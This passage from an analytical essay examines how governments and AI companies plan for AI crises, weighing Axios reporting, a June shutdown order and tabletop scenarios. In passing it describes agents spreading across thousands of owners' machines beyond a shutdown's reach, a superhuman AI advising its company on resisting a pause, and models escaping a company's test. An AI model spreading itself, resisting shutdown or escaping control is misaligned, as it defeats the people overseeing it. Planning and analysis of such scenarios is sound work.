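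The planners' focus on Congress seems a poor guide to the first days of a crisis. According to Axios, the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress before a disaster, so that companies can shape the laws that follow. But the June order required no vote in Congress and went from a phone call to a shutdown in about a day. If the companies' exercises have no player for the commerce secretary, they leave out the official who has already switched off a model. They may well include one, since Axios describes only part of the private meetings.

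Companies also benefit if officials believe that a shutdown is impractical, so their assumptions deserve the same scrutiny as those of a think tank that wants more regulation. The economic assumption confuses what a government can do with what it is willing to do. A president can order a pause that hurts the economy, but his willingness to do so depends partly on how frightened voters are. In a game run by a company, the government player might hold back out of concern for the company's investors and then record that a pause was impossible.

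Many insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to 12 months, but Axios did not say how many people it had asked or how it chose them. It also quoted a Democratic aide who pointed out that Washington had put party differences aside during the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis. But the companies' planners expect politics to stay divided, including within the Democratic Party. An organiser could test both views by running the same disaster with a Congress that acts within two weeks and with one that takes six months.

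### A small and selective record

Five cases are too few to estimate rates, and nearly all concern one administration and two companies. They are also only the cases that became public. If governments sometimes privately ask companies to change a model, and the companies agree, neither side has much reason to disclose it. Quiet failures may be missing too, as the Medicare case suggests. Much of what is known about 12 June comes from unnamed sources who wanted to make their own side look good.

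None of the incidents resembles the crises in the exercises. In June a company that could reach every copy of its model turned it off. The agents in Robot Insurgency are spreading through machines that thousands of owners run in many countries, and a letter from the Commerce Department would not stop them. The June case is therefore weak evidence about whether a government could contain them. It is more useful for judging scenarios in which one identifiable company still controls the dangerous system, such as the leading company in the AI Futures Project's exercise, though the company in June had no superhuman AI advising it on how to resist.

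Capacity may also grow after a shock. At the start of summer 2026, the American government had a testing centre and a new voluntary scheme. By December it had added a force under a named chair, a Justice Department unit and a set of dates by which companies promised to act. The new bodies had little time to show results before the end of the year. The Justice Department unit is supposed to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud, a remit that does not obviously cover models that escape from an American company's own test. Designers who give a future government these institutions should decide what each could do on the first day of a crisis, and with how many people.
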